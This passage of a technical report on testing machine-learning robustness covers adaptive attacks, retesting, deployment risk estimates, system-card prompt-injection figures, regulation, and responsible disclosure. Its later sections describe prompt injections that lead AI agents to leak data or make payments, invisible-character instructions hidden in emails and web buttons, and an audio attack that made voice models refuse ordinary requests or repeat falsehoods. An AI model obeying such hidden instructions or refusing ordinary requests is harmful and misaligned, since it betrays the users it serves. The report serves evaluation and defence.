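with a larger $\lambda$ putting more weight on avoiding detection. Suppose that an attack which ignores the detector fools the model on 900 of 1,000 inputs and the detector catches 855 of them. Only 45 attacks succeed. An attack that also targets the detector might fool the model on just 700 inputs, but if the detector catches only 70, the number of successes rises to 630. The relevant result is the share of inputs that both fool the model and get past the detector, along with the share of ordinary inputs that the detector rejects.

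Tests of input cleaning also have to attack the cleaning step and the classifier together, because images that fool the classifier alone may stop working after cleaning, while others would still fool it. If the attack approximates the cleaning step poorly, the defence can look much stronger than it is, as with diffusion purifiers.

Randomness inside a network raises a similar problem. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a network from units that behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states. Without adversarial training, it scored 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a version of AutoAttack that averages each gradient over 20 random draws. This is higher than the top score on RobustBench, but the researchers warn that the tests are not equivalent. They also compare their network with DiffPure at 71.29%, although DiffPure scored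 much lower in later tests. Habibi and colleagues also ran black-box and transfer attacks and varied the attack strength. The next test should be an adaptive attack on the oscillators by an outside group.

### Limiting harm without mending the model

When a weakness is impractical to remove, the developer can instead change what happens after an error. These measures do not change the model's robust accuracy, so a report should list their effect separately.

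Redundancy means relying on more than one model or sensor. If two models each fail on 10% of attacked inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on 1%. But adversarial examples transfer, so two models trained on similar data may fail on nearly the same inputs, and both could fail on close to 10%. The tester has to attack both at once and measure how often they fail together. A radar and a camera are likely to share fewer weaknesses than two cameras.

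Rate limits are more useful if the operator also looks for accounts that submit long series of nearly identical inputs.

A safe fallback is an action a system takes when it is unsure and that does little harm, such as slowing a car or passing a payment to a person for review. An attacker may want to trigger the fallback, and staff can review only a limited number of payments, so the tester should measure how often an attacker can force the fallback and how often it happens by accident.

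### Why old attacks give a misleading score

After a repair, the easiest test is to rerun the stored adversarial examples from the failed test. The result is nearly always too good, because those examples were built to exploit the old model. Judging by the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues, a developer who reused attacks built on the ordinary network would have measured about 86% accuracy after adversarial training, while a new PGD attack on the trained network left only 45.8%.

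Adding the stored examples to the training data makes the problem worse, because the model can then memorise them. A high score on them is then no evidence of how well it handles other examples.

Retesting a network on new examples from the attack used in its training can also give misleading results. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained ImageNet networks on adversarial examples and found that some were more accurate on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones. They call the cause label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to calculate the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label. One-step attacks produce especially regular perturbations because they change almost every pixel value by exactly the maximum amount allowed. The network learns to predict the label from this pattern instead of from the object.

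A tester can recognise the effect without knowing its cause, because true robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy on the same pictures, since an attacker can always leave a picture unaltered. If a repaired model scores 90% on unaltered pictures and 94% under attack, the attack has made the pictures easier to classify. Calculating the perturbation from the model's own prediction instead of the correct label removes the direct leak of the label, and an iterative attack produces a less predictable pattern.

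### Running the retest

A retest should cover the repair, the rest of the system and ordinary use:

1. Fix the version of the repaired model, including its filters and settings, so that everyone tests the same system.
2. Run the old adversarial examples. A failure here means that the repair did not work, but success only justifies going on.
3. Draw new inputs that the developer did not use for training or for choosing between repairs.
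4. Calculate new attacks on the repaired model, including an adaptive attack aimed at whatever the developer added. For adversarial training, use more steps and restarts than the training did.
5. Try changes that the training left out, such as another norm, a larger budget, a rotation or a different colour of light.
6. Measure ordinary accuracy, overall and for the rare cases that matter most.
7. Test several trained copies if the method gives different results with different random seeds.

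Testing on new inputs matters because developers often try many repairs. If ten repaired models all have a true robust accuracy of 60% and the developer tests each on a separate sample of 1,000 inputs, the best of the ten will score about 62.4% on average, by luck alone. Testing that model again on a sample that nobody has used before removes this upward bias.

The old and new models should be compared for ordinary accuracy on the same inputs. Suppose that on 10,000 inputs the repair corrects 100 old errors and introduces 250 new ones. Accuracy has fallen by 1.5 points, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so the loss is real. The 250 new errors deserve a closer look than the average, because if 40 of them are misclassified stop signs, the repair may have made a car that uses the model more dangerous when no one is attacking it.

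Test results apply only to the version tested. Retraining on new data, compressing the model to run on a cheaper chip or changing how the software resizes pictures can move the decision boundary, and any proof about the old parameters does not carry over to new ones. After a small update, the developer can start by running a short PGD attack and the Square Attack on a fixed set of inputs and investigating any drop in accuracy. Even if the model passes this quick check, the developer should run the full retest before the update reaches users.

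## Deciding whether the system is fit to deploy

Robust accuracy describes a model, but the decision to deploy concerns a whole product and the people it could hurt. Tekeste and colleagues similarly treat robustness as a property of the model, safety as a property of the system, and governance as the job of the organisation that has to enforce both. A product with a fragile model can be safe if something else catches the errors, but ordinary mistakes can do enough harm to make a product dangerous even when its model is robust. Whoever decides therefore has to estimate the combined harm from attacks and ordinary errors and compare it with a limit chosen in advance.

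### From a misread sign to a crash

Suppose a car maker plans to sell 100,000 cars whose cruise control adopts the speed limits that the camera reads, as the Tesla in McAfee's test did. The main danger is that a car adopts a limit that is far too high. Several things have to go wrong before anyone gets hurt, so the expected number of injury crashes per year is

$$H = N \times p_{\text{model}} \times p_{\text{car}} \times p_{\text{on}} \times p_{\text{driver}} \times p_{\text{crash}}$$

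Here $N$ is the number of times a car passes a sign, and each $p$ is the chance of one step, given that the earlier steps have happened. All the figures below are illustrative assumptions. Vandals alter 20 signs a year, each sign stays altered for ten days, and 50 of these cars pass it every day. Each car also passes 5,000 unaltered signs a year.

| Step (assumed figures) | Altered signs | Unaltered signs |
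|---|---|---|
| Passes per year | 10,000 | 500 million |
| The model misreads the sign as a much higher limit | 60% | 0.2% |
| The car adopts the wrong limit | 33% | 25% |
| Cruise control is on and follows signs | 25% | 25% |
| The driver does not react in time | 10% | 10% |
| A crash with injuries follows | 1% | 0.1% |
| **Injury crashes per year** | **0.5** | **6.25** |

A crash is more likely at an altered sign because an attacker can choose one on a sharp bend or near a school. But misreadings of ordinary signs cause more than twelve times as many crashes as attacks do, because the cars pass so many ordinary signs.

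This affects which repair is worth making. Adversarial training that halved the attack's success rate would prevent 0.25 crashes a year, but if it also made ordinary misreadings a tenth more common, it would cause about 0.6 more. Checking each speed limit against a digital map helps with both attacks and ordinary misreadings. If the check rejects nine out of ten wrong limits, the total falls from 6.75 crashes a year to about 0.68. A maker that had decided to accept at most one crash a year from wrong limits could then release the function. A fuller calculation would also count the crashes that the function prevents by keeping drivers to the real limit.

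The maker should also find out which assumptions could reverse the decision. Suppose that the car adopted the wrong limit in 6 of 30 passes on a test track. The true rate could be from 8% to 39%, but with the map check, this uncertainty changes the total by only about 0.05 crashes. If 0.2% of uncorrected ordinary errors led to a crash instead of 0.1%, the total would rise to 1.3 and the function would fail. Better data on how drivers react and how often they crash would therefore help more than further track tests of the attack.

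### What the attacker stands to gain

The number of altered signs is the hardest assumption to check, because it depends on what attackers want. Each altered sign makes about 25 cars follow a wrong limit before the map check, so if altering one costs €20 in time and materials, the attacker spends less than €1 per car. That might appeal to someone who wants to film the result. Someone who wanted to injure a particular person would have about one chance in 20,000 each time that person drove past, and would probably choose another method. The most likely attackers are therefore pranksters, whose numbers could jump after a popular video. With the map check, 150 altered signs a year would bring the total to the limit of one crash.

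Attackers who want money respond more directly to the success rate. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, brings in $G$ and costs $C$, it pays only when

$$pG > C$$

Suppose that fooling a bank's face check is worth €5,000 and each attempt costs €50. At a success rate of 2%, an attempt brings in €100 on average, so criminals have reason to keep trying. At 0.5%, it brings in €25, less than it costs. A modest improvement in robustness could therefore end such attacks, whereas in the cruise-control example it would hardly matter. However, the cost can fall suddenly if someone automates the attack, so the bank should repeat the calculation regularly.

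### Whether adversarial scores predict ordinary failures

Since ordinary errors can outweigh attacks, it would be convenient if one adversarial test measured both. There is a real connection in the case of random noise. For a linear classifier, the L2 distance from a picture to the nearest error is

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\mu$ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the function used for the certified radius in randomised smoothing. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example with noise of 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. The nearest error is then 0.23 away, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 away. Reducing the error rate to one in a million would move the nearest error only to 0.48. A classifier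 can therefore seem almost perfect in random noise and still have an adversarial example close to the picture.

Neural networks are not linear, but most of the pictures that Ford and colleagues tested came close to this prediction. They also tried several published defences that only masked gradients, and none improved accuracy in noise. An auditor can treat a defence's failure to improve accuracy in noise as a warning sign, and testing for it takes far less work than an adaptive attack. The sign is not conclusive, because the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues became more robust to small perturbations without doing better in noise.

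The connection is weaker for other kinds of image damage. Adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network handle blur and noise better but fog and low contrast worse. At the most severe contrast setting, it scored 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. A maker of road cameras who looked only at robust accuracy could choose the network that handles fog worse.

The way a tester stores the pictures can change the test results. One ImageNet network correctly classified 57% of very noisy pictures when the software added the noise directly, but only 10% of similar pictures read from compressed files. People could hardly see the difference. Test pictures should therefore go through the same compression as pictures in the product.

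Researchers create noise and simulated fog by altering existing pictures. In a natural shift, the pictures are unaltered but come from a different source than the training data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. More accurate networks usually do better on new pictures as well, so the researchers calculated what they call effective robustness:

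$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the usual test pictures, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new ones, and $\beta$ is the accuracy we would expect on the new pictures from an ordinary network with the same $\mathrm{acc}_1$. If a network scores 76% on the new pictures and $\beta$ is 74%, its effective robustness is 2 percentage points.

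On ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original ImageNet test with newly collected photographs, effective robustness had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to simulated corruptions and practically none (−0.05) with robustness to adversarial attacks. More varied training data was the only measure that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The best network trained on such data reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

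Small changes between neighbouring video frames were an exception. On two video collections, adversarially trained networks did 6.7 and 4.9 points better than expected from their ordinary accuracy. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames than ResNet-50 networks without adversarial training, because they had lost so much ordinary accuracy.

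Later work on driving scenes is more favourable to simulated tests. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) studies models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. The models' average performance under simulated corruptions correlated strongly with their performance on real photographs taken in bad weather and poor light. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern, including a strong correlation for simulated snow.

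The two sets of results measure different things, because the driving studies correlate models' scores in simulated and real weather directly, while Taori and colleagues first remove the effect of general accuracy. Suppose one model scores 80% in clear weather, 60% in simulated fog and 55% in real fog, and another scores 90%, 70% and 65%. Simulated fog ranks the models in the same order as real fog, but so does clear weather, and both models lose 25 points in real fog. Simulated fog also imitates a known condition, whereas nobody can fully specify how ImageNetV2 differs from the original test. Simulated weather is therefore a reasonable way to choose between models for driving, but it can't show how many errors the chosen model will make on real roads.

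To estimate the ordinary error rate in the cruise-control example, the maker needs recordings of unaltered signs from the countries where it will sell the cars, in the seasons when they will be driven. Neither kind of simulated test can supply that rate. If the car adopted a wrong speed limit at 3 of 6,000 signs, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 700, and the estimated total would exceed one crash a year even with the map check. With 30 errors at 60,000 signs, the true rate is probably no higher than one in 1,400. The total would then stay below one crash a year, but only if there were no more than about 40 altered signs a year, instead of 150. Simulated fog and blur can help the maker decide where to record more, and it still needs adversarial tests to assess the attacks.

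### What system cards report before a release

Developers of large language models publish test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Most adversarial tests for AI agents concern prompt injection. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, built a widely used benchmark from attacks that people submitted in public competitions. An attack succeeds if the agent takes a harmful action, such as leaking private data or making a payment.

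The table combines figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and a VentureBeat report on an older Claude model. The success rate is the chance that at least one attempt works.

| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 1.0% |
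| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, trained attacker, coding | 200 | 31 of 40 scenarios |
| The same, with injection detectors | 200 | 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

Attack success against Claude Fable 5.1 varied widely with the type of attacker. On the coding part of the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks allowed 15 attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time. In a separate coding test, an automated attacker succeeded in 31 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. The benchmark reuses stored attacks that worked on other models. Gray Swan had trained the automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can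 give a false sense of security.

Anthropic's models also rank differently on the two tests. On the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 did worse than Fable 5.1, with an attack success rate of 4.8% after 15 attempts. Against the trained attacker, Opus 5 did better, with 2.68% of attempts succeeding compared with 9.26% for Fable 5.1. A company choosing between the models should look at the test that best matches its own product and attackers.

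An average over attempts can hide large differences between scenarios. If each attempt against Fable 5.1 had an independent 9.26% chance of succeeding, 200 attempts would break almost every scenario, but all 200 failed in nine of the 40. Customers should ask to see the results for each scenario, especially those that involve payments or private data.

Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the exact setup, and they risk detection when they try repeatedly. But an attacker can send the same email to many people. At a success rate of 0.1%, an email read by 1,000 agents would succeed once on average.

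OpenAI's models improved more on its internal tests than on external ones. In the internal tests, the share of hidden instructions that succeeded fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, a factor of 18. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the rate fell by a factor of about three. The measures differ, but OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, the automated attacker used in the internal tests, so the models may have become especially good at resisting GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such rates are not the probability of a real breach. Estimating that probability would also require knowing, among other things, what the agent can do and how often attackers try.

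The two companies' benchmark figures are not exactly comparable either, because OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic left out its prompt injection detectors. Anthropic did keep other filters, which sent 23% of the runs to an older Claude model.

OpenAI's card includes a test that pairs images with forbidden requests and checks whether the reply is safe, but the test does not measure how the model handles small changes to pixels. None of the figures in the table covers altered sound, so a company that builds a voice assistant on one of these models has to run its own tests for attacks such as AudioHijack.

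### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Paragraph 4 suggests backup systems and fail-safe plans for handling errors and faults. Paragraph 5 requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. The article sets no perturbation budget, number of attempts or minimum robust accuracy, and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to inform the standards that should fill the gaps.

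Companies have more time to prepare than the Act originally gave them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices. It will not apply directly to the cruise control, because cars have their own approval rules. The EU is supposed to add the Act's requirements to those rules through later legislation. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it does not set a maximum success rate for attacks.

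For cars, the main binding rule on attacks is UN Regulation 155, which the EU and many other countries apply. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its system of managing cybersecurity. Before a new type of vehicle can go on sale, the manufacturer must also assess the risks, take countermeasures and test whether they work. The approval authority can refuse a vehicle if the manufacturer hasn't handled the risks adequately, but the regulation sets no threshold for misread signs or missed pedestrians.

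Standards offer more help with methods. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, manufacturers derive safety requirements for each AI component and build a documented argument that the component meets them. ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part surveys statistical, formal and empirical tests, and its second explains how to use formal methods, such as the verifiers that prove properties of small networks. Both leave the developer to choose the thresholds.

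NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a voluntary taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. It provides a shared vocabulary but no test procedure or pass mark. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities and by the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack occurs, and it treats predictive and generative AI separately.

A company can therefore follow all of these documents and still have to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. It should set that limit before it sees the test results and explain the choice, because it could always choose a limit just high enough for the product to pass afterwards.

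### What a usable test report contains

A test report should let one reader repeat the test and another judge the decision. Tekeste and colleagues recommend reporting ordinary and robust accuracy together, with the attack settings and the limits on queries and computation. Alan Turing Institute's *Adversarial Robustness Testing* warns that tests on narrow data can miss weaknesses that appear in real use, and that some attacks assume an unrealistic degree of control over the input. The report therefore also needs to describe where the inputs came from and who could carry out each attack. For the cruise control, it might look like this, again with assumed figures:

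| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Car model, camera, software version and map version, with the map check switched on or off as stated |
| Attacker | A person at the roadside with €20 of materials, an identical car for practice and no access to the software |
| Inputs | 60,000 unaltered signs recorded in four seasons, and altered signs on a closed track |
| Attacks | Tape, a projected sign, and stickers built on two surrogate models, with code versions and settings |
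| Success under attack | The car adopted a wrong limit in 6 of 30 passes without the map check (8% to 39%) |
| Ordinary errors | The car adopted a wrong limit at 30 of 60,000 signs without the map check |
| Effect of safeguards | The map check rejected 90% of wrong limits, counted separately for altered and unaltered signs |
| Expected harm | About 0.7 injury crashes a year, with the calculation and the source of every assumption |
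| Not tested | Snow-covered signs, speeds above 100 km/h, and attacks on the map |
| Decision | Release with the map check, against a limit of one crash a year set before testing |
| Conditions | Suspend the function after 40 altered signs in a year, and retest after every update to the camera software |

The report should also name who accepted the remaining risk and who is responsible for counting altered signs after release. If nobody counts them, the condition about 40 signs gives no protection.

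## Publishing attacks that others could misuse

Testers who find a weakness in their own company's product can report it to whoever decides on the product's release, but those who find one in someone else's product have to decide whom to tell, how much detail to give and when. Security researchers have a routine for this, but it assumes that someone is responsible for the weakness and can fix it, and both assumptions are often false for adversarial examples.

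### Why the usual routine fits badly

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a weakness first reports it privately to the company that makes the product. The company prepares a patch, and the finder publishes once users can install it. If the company does nothing, the finder usually publishes after a set period. McAfee gave Tesla and Mobileye 90 days before publishing its tests of speed limit signs altered with tape. Many flaws also receive a CVE identifier, which companies can look up in a public catalogue to check whether they use the affected software.

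In March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports between researchers and vendors, published a vulnerability note on adversarial examples in general. The note treats them as a flaw in the way neural networks learn, so it could apply to almost any product that contains a neural network. It lists no affected vendors, and every field of its severity score is blank. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution, but recommended adversarial training, tests with known attacks and ordinary security measures around the model.

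*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) asks what would change if machine learning flaws received CVE identifiers. An identifier for a flaw in one trained model would be useful because a company could check whether it runs that model, but an identifier for a flaw in a training method would apply to nearly everyone and might never expire.

Finders and vendors also have a harder time agreeing on what counts as a repair. A patch for ordinary software usually closes a hole completely, while retraining may only lower an attack's success rate from 60% to 20%. The two sides should therefore agree on a standard in advance. The finder should report the model version, the access the attacker needs, and the number of attempts and successes. Sending a few working inputs helps the vendor reproduce the problem, but the retest needs new ones.

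One weakness can involve several vendors. Mobileye made the camera that misread the taped sign, but Tesla let cruise control adopt the speed limit the camera read. Either company could have reduced the danger, so McAfee was right to tell both.

### How much researchers have revealed

McAfee named the companies, showed where the tape went and published a table of its tests. Wang and colleagues were more cautious with their traffic-sign study. They informed the makers of all four cars but did not publish which of the five listed models missed stop signs. Withholding the names makes an attack less convenient, but an attacker could try all five models. It also leaves owners unable to find out whether their car is affected. The paper reports no replies from the manufacturers, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them fixed the flaw.

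Chen and colleagues revealed far more about AudioHijack. They sent Mistral AI and Microsoft examples of the attack, then published the companies' names, the method, the code and the data. In their ethics statement, they argue that raising awareness outweighs the risk of misuse. However, most of the defences they tried had failed, so they released a working attack before a dependable repair existed. CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* reports that Microsoft acknowledged the findings to the magazine IEEE Spectrum, but this does not show that Microsoft had fixed the problem.

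Academic conferences encourage this kind of release. The conference version of the paper by Chen and colleagues carries a badge showing that its research materials are available. Such badges reward researchers for letting others check their work, and a researcher who withholds attack code does not get one.

Sato and colleagues informed companies whose vehicles use LiDAR before publishing their attack on the LiDAR of a car travelling at 60 km/h. Defences such as random timing and pulse fingerprints are built into the sensor, so a full repair might require new hardware. Software that detects flooding of the sensor and slows the car could be available sooner.

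### Toolkits for testers and attackers

Anyone can download software that generates adversarial examples. The best-known toolkits are CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM started. The user loads a model, chooses an attack and a limit on how much it may change each input, and receives the altered inputs. ART also includes defences and attacks that poison training data. CERT/CC recommended all three to developers in 2020, because a company that had to write every attack itself would probably test less.

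An attacker can run the same software on a surrogate model, but the toolkits do not provide access to the target, and a digital attack from a toolkit may not work once printed or played aloud. Poor default settings can also weaken an attack, as Cinà and colleagues found with ART's version of APGD. A weakened attack is a bigger problem for testers, who may mistake its failure for robustness, than for attackers, who can see that it failed and try something else.

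Withdrawing the toolkits would achieve little now. *Hacking AI*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that attack code for machine learning had already spread widely. New attacks also reuse public components. To attack live transcription, Xie and colleagues used openly licensed speech and language models, and they wrote their own version of an earlier attack for comparison. Skilled attackers could have obtained most of the parts even if Xie and colleagues had kept their code secret.

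### What openness has achieved

The best-supported argument for openness is that it allows independent checking. Researchers have shown that dozens of published defences fail, and public code made many of these tests possible. Secrecy made the traffic-sign study harder because Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks and check the copies before they could attribute an attack's failure to the car's resistance.

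Studying attacks can also lead to better defences. The University of Texas at San Antonio describes an attack called NUIT that controls voice assistants with sounds people cannot hear, played, for instance, in an online video. Xu, one of the researchers, says the defence is simple but they had to discover the attack first. The need to discover attacks is a good reason to do the research and tell vendors, but not necessarily to publish working code.

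There is less evidence that publication makes vendors act. McAfee's findings led to no announced repair of the cameras already on the road, and its report doesn't show that its findings caused the improvement in Mobileye's newer cameras. But publication gave owners of the older cars a reason to watch their speed when cruise control followed signs.

Supporters of openness also argue that attackers would find the same weaknesses anyway. The argument is convincing for a strip of tape on a sign, which someone could try without knowing anything about machine learning, but much less so for AudioHijack, because nobody is likely to discover one of its recordings by chance.

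### Phishers who borrowed a famous technique

Microsoft (2026) documented a phishing campaign that used a technique AI security researchers had made famous. In "ASCII smuggling", an attacker writes text in characters that most screens don't display but software can read. During 2025, researchers often used it to show how a web page or email could give hidden instructions to an AI assistant. Microsoft then wrote a detection rule for such emails. About 21,000 messages matched the rule on 8 February 2026, and more than 1.3 million matched it the next day.

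In the messages Microsoft sampled, the senders had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding", so that a filter looking for those words might miss them. The sampled messages contained no hidden instructions. These emails are plainly adversarial examples, because people read the usual word while the filter receives a different one. The campaign sent up to 2.37 million of them a day, almost stopped at weekends, and used the technique heavily for about three months.

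The case shows that criminals pick up ideas from published research, but not that publication caused much harm. Spammers had been splitting words with other invisible characters for years. The wider campaign began before the senders adopted these characters and continued after they dropped them. Over 99% of the messages triggered protections that did not depend on spotting the characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation. If that share also held on the busiest day, fewer than 24,000 messages got past those protections that day.

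The research also helped defenders. Microsoft found the emails because it was already looking for hidden instructions to AI assistants. The invisible characters are so rare in ordinary mail that they are a good warning sign, as long as the detection rule makes an exception for the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain them. The senders had used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email marketing service, and Microsoft informed the company before publishing. ActiveCampaign tested the technique and said that its filters classified emails the same way with and without the characters.

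Microsoft found over 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking such a button could send the user's AI assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Freely available tools made these prompts easier to add. The case shows that people with little interest in security research will use a technique once someone has turned it into a ready-made tool, though it is not evidence of crime, since the companies wanted publicity.

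### Skill, slow repairs and shared components

The case for restraint in publishing depends partly on how much skill an attack still requires after publication. In UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the traffic-sign study, Wang says that an attacker would need only free software, a computer with a graphics card and a colour printer. Those are enough to make a sticker, but most of the stickers made by Wang's own team of specialists failed when tested on the cars, which suggests that making one that works is much harder.

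AudioHijack is easier to reuse because its code is public. Altering a one-minute recording took 32 minutes, and a ten-minute recording took 107 minutes, on a server with two professional graphics cards, which an attacker could rent. Withholding code probably delays attackers less than it did in 2020, because AI agents can now write the code for many attacks and may need only a detailed description of the method.

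How quickly a flaw can be repaired depends on the product. A company that runs a voice agent on its own servers can add a confirmation step for every user at once, but the developer of an open model cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. Cars are also slow to repair. Mobileye's cameras were in more than 40 million vehicles in 2020, and although McAfee showed the error only on an older version, many cars with that version would stay on the road for years. A 90-day deadline makes sense for software that updates itself, but not for a camera that the owner will never replace.

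A published attack can also harm products that the researchers never tested. Chen and colleagues optimised recordings on the small model Voxtral-Mini. The same recordings made the commercial Voxtral-Small refuse ordinary requests in 65% of attempts and repeat a false statement in 37%. The attack carried over because the two models process sound in the same way. Before publishing, researchers should therefore check which other products use the same components and inform the makers of those products too.

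### Legal protection and bug bounties

Testers can face legal trouble even if they mean well. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to use the main computer crime law against good-faith security research, meaning tests that aim to find or fix a flaw and avoid harming anyone. A US copyright exemption also allows researchers to bypass software locks on devices they lawfully own, including cars. Companies can still sue testers for breaking their terms of service or close their accounts. Testers are safer with written permission that names the systems and the kinds of attack.

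Physical tests raise further problems. Altering a public road sign can be an offence whatever the tester intended, and other drivers never agreed to take part. Sato and colleagues used a private road, and Wang and colleagues used an empty car park. Chen and colleagues reached the commercial voice agents only through the companies' official interfaces and used no personal data.

A bug bounty is a programme in which a company pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, usually under rules that promise not to sue them. Many programmes were slow to accept model failures. When OpenAI opened its bounty in April 2023, it excluded them, saying they were not separate bugs that a company can fix directly. Under its October 2023 rules, Google accepted adversarial perturbations if an attacker could reliably fool a security control and gain from it, but not wrong answers that led to no plausible harm. In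 August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for methods that got past its model's safety rules across many topics.

Google's condition makes sense for adversarial examples. Almost any image classifier misclassifies some altered picture, so a company that paid for every such picture would run out of money without becoming safer. A bounty can instead reward attacks that achieve a harmful goal, such as making a voice assistant send private data in at least 5 of 20 attempts. The company should also say whether finders may publish afterwards, because paying them for permanent silence would deprive other vendors of the warning.

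### Options between full release and silence

A rough calculation shows why the speed of repair matters so much. If $r$ is the number of harmful attacks per month and $T$ the number of months until the repair, publishing immediately does less harm than silence when

$$r_{\text{published}}\,T_{\text{published}} < r_{\text{silent}}\,T_{\text{silent}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers who find a weakness themselves use it once a month, and that publication raises this to six times a month. If public pressure makes the vendor repair the product in 3 months instead of 24, there are 18 attacks with publication and 24 without it. If the vendor would repair it within 6 months of a private report, delaying publication until then limits the attacks to 6. For a car camera that stays in use unrepaired for 60 months either way, there are 360 attacks with publication and 60 without it.

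The finder can rarely know these numbers, but can often tell whether a repair is possible and whether the attack is hard to rediscover. Those two facts narrow down the choice:

| Option | What the public receives | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Full release at once | Method, code and product names | Attackers already use the technique, or it is so simple that secrecy protects nobody |
| Full release after a delay | The same, once the vendor has had time to act | The vendor can repair all copies within months |
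| Release without product names | Method and overall results | Repairs are slow, but other researchers and manufacturers need to know that the weakness exists |
| Code for approved testers | Method and results, with code on request | Others need to check the attack, and rebuilding it takes real skill |
| Defence first | A filter or test, with few details of the attack | A simple measure blocks the attack, such as removing invisible characters before filtering |
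| Private report only | Nothing for now | The attack could kill people, no repair exists, and others are unlikely to find it soon |

Anyone who reports an attack privately should set a date for reconsidering whether to keep it private, because someone else may publish the same attack, or the vendor may stop working on a fix once nobody is asking about it. If the vendor still has no fix by that date, the finder can turn to a regulator or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which can contact other manufacturers without giving the public a working attack.
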